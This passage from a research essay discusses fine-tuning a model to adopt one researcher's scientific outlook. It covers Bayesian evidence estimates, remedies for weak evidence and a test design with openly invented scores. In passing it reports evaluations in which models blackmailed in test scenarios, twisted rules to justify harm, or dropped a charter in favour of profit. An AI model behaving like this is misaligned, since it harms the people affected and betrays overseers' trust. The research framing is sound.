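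Transfer was weaker in experiments with more specific rules. Baines and colleagues' larger model, for example, followed the charter clauses only about half the time when its training examples didn't cover them. Training also sometimes changes conduct only in situations close to the examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios.

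R's distrust of single benchmarks may be an easier case, because applying it to farming takes little new knowledge. A current model can already tell whether anyone has repeated a trial, so it only has to learn to check without being asked. Other parts of R's outlook, such as knowing which surprising results deserve some credit, probably depend more on expertise in the subject and would be less likely to carry over.

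### Whether it beats the model's expectations

*TIGER* shows that training on personal data can make a model's preferences differ greatly from general opinion. On new research requests, models trained on two PhD researchers' ratings predicted which of two ideas each researcher preferred with 76.6% and 80.0% accuracy. Models trained the same way on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings predicted the same preferences with only 54.4% and 45.8% accuracy.

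An AI judge is a weak baseline, though, and a good estimate of researchers' general preferences is much harder to beat. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven quantum researchers choose between pairs of research proposals. Each researcher made 15 choices for training and 10 for testing. A model of the general population's taste, with no information about the individual, scored 0.680 on the test choices. Adapting it to each researcher raised the score to 0.693. With only 70 test choices, that gain amounts to roughly one more correct prediction.

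The researchers then replaced the population model with others and adapted each one using the same 15 choices. The final scores ranged from 0.583 to 0.693, so the starting model still affected the scores after adaptation to the personal data.

But 15 choices are very few, and an average can hide the cases that matter most. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs. On each of those pairs, a population model must be wrong about one of the two, but the adapted models got more of these conflicting choices right when they could learn rules specific to each person. For R, the average over all questions would likewise reveal little about the questions on which R is unusual.

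### How many posts it would take

If each post is evidence about its author, we can estimate how much evidence a model would need. Let $H_R$ be the hypothesis that the author has R's unusual outlook and $H_S$ the hypothesis that the author has a standard expert's. After $n$ independent posts $d_1, \dots, d_n$,

$$\frac{P(H_R \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(H_S \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)} = \frac{P(H_R)}{P(H_S)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid H_R)}{P(d_i \mid H_S)}$$

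The numbers here are invented. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 99 against R's outlook, because few researchers share it. Suppose also that, for each post, 60% of people with R's outlook and 50% of standard experts would have written something like it. Each post then multiplies the odds by 1.2. After 20 posts, the odds have grown by a factor of $1.2^{20} \approx 38$, and the probability of R's outlook is about 28%. After 40 posts, the factor is about 1,470 and the probability is about 94%.

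Real posts are rarely so tidy. The table shows what happens to the 94% when the same 40 posts contain weaker evidence.

| What the 40 posts contain | Probability of R's outlook |
|---|---|
| 40 independent judgments, each favoring it by 1.2 | 94% |
| 40 independent judgments, each favoring it by 1.1 | 31% |
| 20 judgments favoring it by 1.2, and 20 posts that either outlook would have produced | 28% |
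| 35 judgments favoring it by 1.2, and 5 favoring the standard outlook by 2 | 16% |
| 10 judgments favoring it by 1.2, each repeated in four posts | 6% |

A description of how a test works has a factor of 1, because R and a standard expert would write it in much the same way. Repetition weakens the evidence even more. If R makes the same complaint about the same benchmark in four posts, the last three add almost no evidence, because anyone who had made it once would probably make it again.

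Similar posts can't distinguish R's outlook from a third hypothesis that fits them equally well, however many there are. Suppose the probabilities start at 1% for R's outlook, 4% for general pessimism and 95% for the standard outlook, and each post is 1.2 times as likely under either of the first two as under the standard outlook. Forty posts almost eliminate the standard outlook, but they leave general pessimism at 79% and R's outlook at 20%. More posts like these can't raise R's outlook above 20%.

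Fine-tuning does not literally carry out this calculation. Training several times on the same 20 posts keeps adjusting the weights, even though the repetition provides no new evidence. A model might then express R's doubts very strongly without any better grounds for choosing R's outlook over pessimism.

### Three ways to strengthen the evidence

If R's posts contain too little evidence of R's outlook, someone could add explicit descriptions of that outlook, R's reasons for past judgments, or more writing like the posts.

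A good description provides the most evidence per sentence. If a colleague would be 50 times as likely to write "R distrusts single benchmarks" if it were true than if it were false, the sentence provides as much evidence as about 21 of the posts in the calculation. Paraphrases of it add no new evidence, but they help a model act on what it has read. In Li and colleagues' email-agent tests, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach the same level of conduct when it had first read documents about its principles, and Qwen3-32B needed about a sixtieth as many.

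The main risk is that the examples will contradict the description. The model that Baines and colleagues trained on the charter mostly stopped following it when 2% of the examples favored profit. When 2% of the examples favored the charter, the model trained on profit-seeking documents also changed, going from choosing profit 92% of the time to 46%. This suggests that the charter was not just an unusually weak motive. If R judged friends' results leniently in a few posts, those posts might undo much of what a profile had taught. A description can also be wrong about R.

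R could supply reasons by returning to old verdicts, such as "too early to tell", and adding a paragraph on what was missing. Claude learned more from well-reasoned responses than from merely correct ones, and Li and colleagues have related evidence. They wrote three documents containing the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third added more detailed rules to match the second's length. Both the explanations and the extra detail reduced harmful conduct, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting the rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B twisted them this way in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed ones and 2% with the explanations.

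Reasons are especially useful for R because they can distinguish between hypotheses that fit the verdicts equally well. For example, "The test problems had been online for a year" fits a distrust of weak tests much better than pessimism or a dislike of companies. However, writing reasons takes R's time, and R may misremember an old reason or replace it with a better one.

More of the same writing is the easiest remedy to apply, if R has unpublished drafts, but the posts will tend to repeat one another. If every pair of posts has a correlation of $\rho$ in the evidence it provides, a standard formula says that $n$ posts are worth about

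$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, 40 posts are worth about 8, and 400 are worth fewer than 10. Examples alone can sometimes catch up. When the examples included written reasoning, Li and colleagues' Qwen3-32B eventually behaved about as well without the documents as with them. But they went up to 80,000 examples, and R is not going to write 80,000 posts.

It therefore seems best to start with R's reasons, particularly for a varied set of cases that includes results R accepted. A modest number of descriptions, checked by R, could then make clear which rule the cases share. New posts are worth collecting mainly when they cover new subjects. This ranking is a judgment based on experiments on AI principles, and the test of whether R's outlook carries over could also compare the remedies directly.

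### A decisive test

The test should be designed so that the only good explanation for a high score is that the model learned R's outlook. It would begin with everything R wrote before a certain date, except passages where R describes R's own habits, since the model could otherwise succeed by applying a rule it had read. Passages where R gives reasons for particular verdicts can stay.

The test questions would come from R's later writing on subjects that the earlier posts never cover. This later writing must also be newer than the base model's training data. *PreScience* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting scientific developments, also uses a strict date cutoff. When a model has to predict a researcher's next co-authors, it receives a date, and its search tools return no papers from after that date. But limiting search doesn't remove what the model learned in pre-training, so for R the choice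 of base model matters as much as the cutoff.

Another weakness of later posts is that R chooses what to write about and may choose mostly results that deserve doubt. R should therefore also judge a set of new results, some weak and some strong, and seal the answers before anyone trains a model.

Each question would describe a result in neutral words and ask whether to accept it. *MirrorMind* (2025) takes a similar precaution in its benchmark of 200 scientists, which has separate questions on each scientist's factual record and intellectual style. The answer options are machine-written summaries, so a model can't pick the right one by recognizing the scientist's wording. If the models also explain their verdicts, the grader should score the verdict and the reasoning separately. In *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for imitating individuals, a judge compares each imitated reply with the person's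 real one on opinion, on logic and facts, and on style. A test of outlook should give the most weight to the verdict and ignore style.

The model trained on R's posts would then face three others:

- The original model, without fine-tuning, shows what R's posts added. It should give its own view and also say what R would think, in case it already knew R's work from pre-training.
- A model trained on a colleague's posts, matched to R's in subject, length and format, shows what any such blog would have taught.
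- A model trained on the same amount of text from many researchers in the field shows whether R's posts taught anything beyond ordinary expertise.

A model trained on a colleague's judgments could be a strong baseline for predicting a researcher's preferences. In *TIGER*, a model trained on the other PhD researcher's ratings predicted the first researcher's preferences only about 2 points less accurately than a model trained on the first researcher's own ratings. For the second researcher, the gap was about 5 points. A model of the field's preferences may also be a strong baseline. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model on citations, as a measure of what the scientific community values, and its judgments generalized to later papers and to fields it had not trained on.

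All the fine-tuned models should share the same base model and settings, and the experimenters should train each one several times. They should choose the settings on practice questions and use the final questions only once. Blandfort and Pawar worked this way and avoided a mistake. In their practice data, models seemed to have some special knowledge of themselves on two of the evaluations, but this did not hold up in the final data.

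### Scoring an invented result

Suppose the test has 200 questions, each answered "accept" or "doubt". Before any training, a panel of R's colleagues answers them all. R agrees with most of the panel on 120 questions and disagrees on 80. These numbers and all the scores below are invented.

| Who answers | Agreed questions (120) | Contested questions (80) | All questions (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
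| Original model | 85% | 30% | 63% |
| Model trained on the field | 90% | 25% | 64% |
| Model trained on a colleague | 90% | 35% | 68% |
| Model trained on R | 85% | 55% | 73% |
| R, answering again a month later | 95% | 85% | 91% |

Over all the questions, R's model leads the colleague's by only 5 points, because most questions don't distinguish R from anyone else. On the contested questions it leads by 20. We can express this as a share of the distance between the colleague's model and R's own consistency:

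$$\frac{55 - 35}{85 - 35} = 0.40$$

By this measure, R's posts gave the model 40% of what there was to learn about R in particular. (A perfect forecaster could score slightly above R's 85%, because it would always choose the answer R gives more often.)

The test needs agreed questions as well as contested ones. The contested questions are those on which R departs from the field, so they are unfair to the field model. A model that contradicted experts at random would also look good on them, but it would do badly on the agreed questions. In the table, R's model does as well on the agreed questions as the original model and slightly worse than the colleague's, so it has not simply learned to contradict experts.

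Chance could also explain the 20-point lead, depending on the number of contested questions. Suppose there are 80, and R's model alone is right on 24 and the colleague's model alone is right on 8. The 95% margin of error is then about 13 points either way, so the lead is clearly above zero. With only 20 contested questions and the same proportions, the margin would be about 26 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Differences between training runs would widen both margins.

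As a final check, the colleague would answer the same questions. R's model should predict R better than it predicts the colleague, and the colleague's model should do the reverse. This resembles Blandfort and Pawar's measure of self-advantage, and it would detect a model that was merely better at the task in general.

If R's model failed, further questions could show which premise was wrong. A model that predicts R's verdicts on new benchmarks but not on farm trials has learned a pattern that doesn't carry over to the trials. If the model answers well when asked what R would say, but gives the usual expert answer when asked for its own view, it has learned about R but the Assistant hasn't adopted R's outlook. If it gives the usual expert answer to both questions, there may have been too few posts to overcome the model's existing tendencies, or it may never have learned the pattern. Adding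 R's reasons to the training data and retesting with new questions would help distinguish these explanations.
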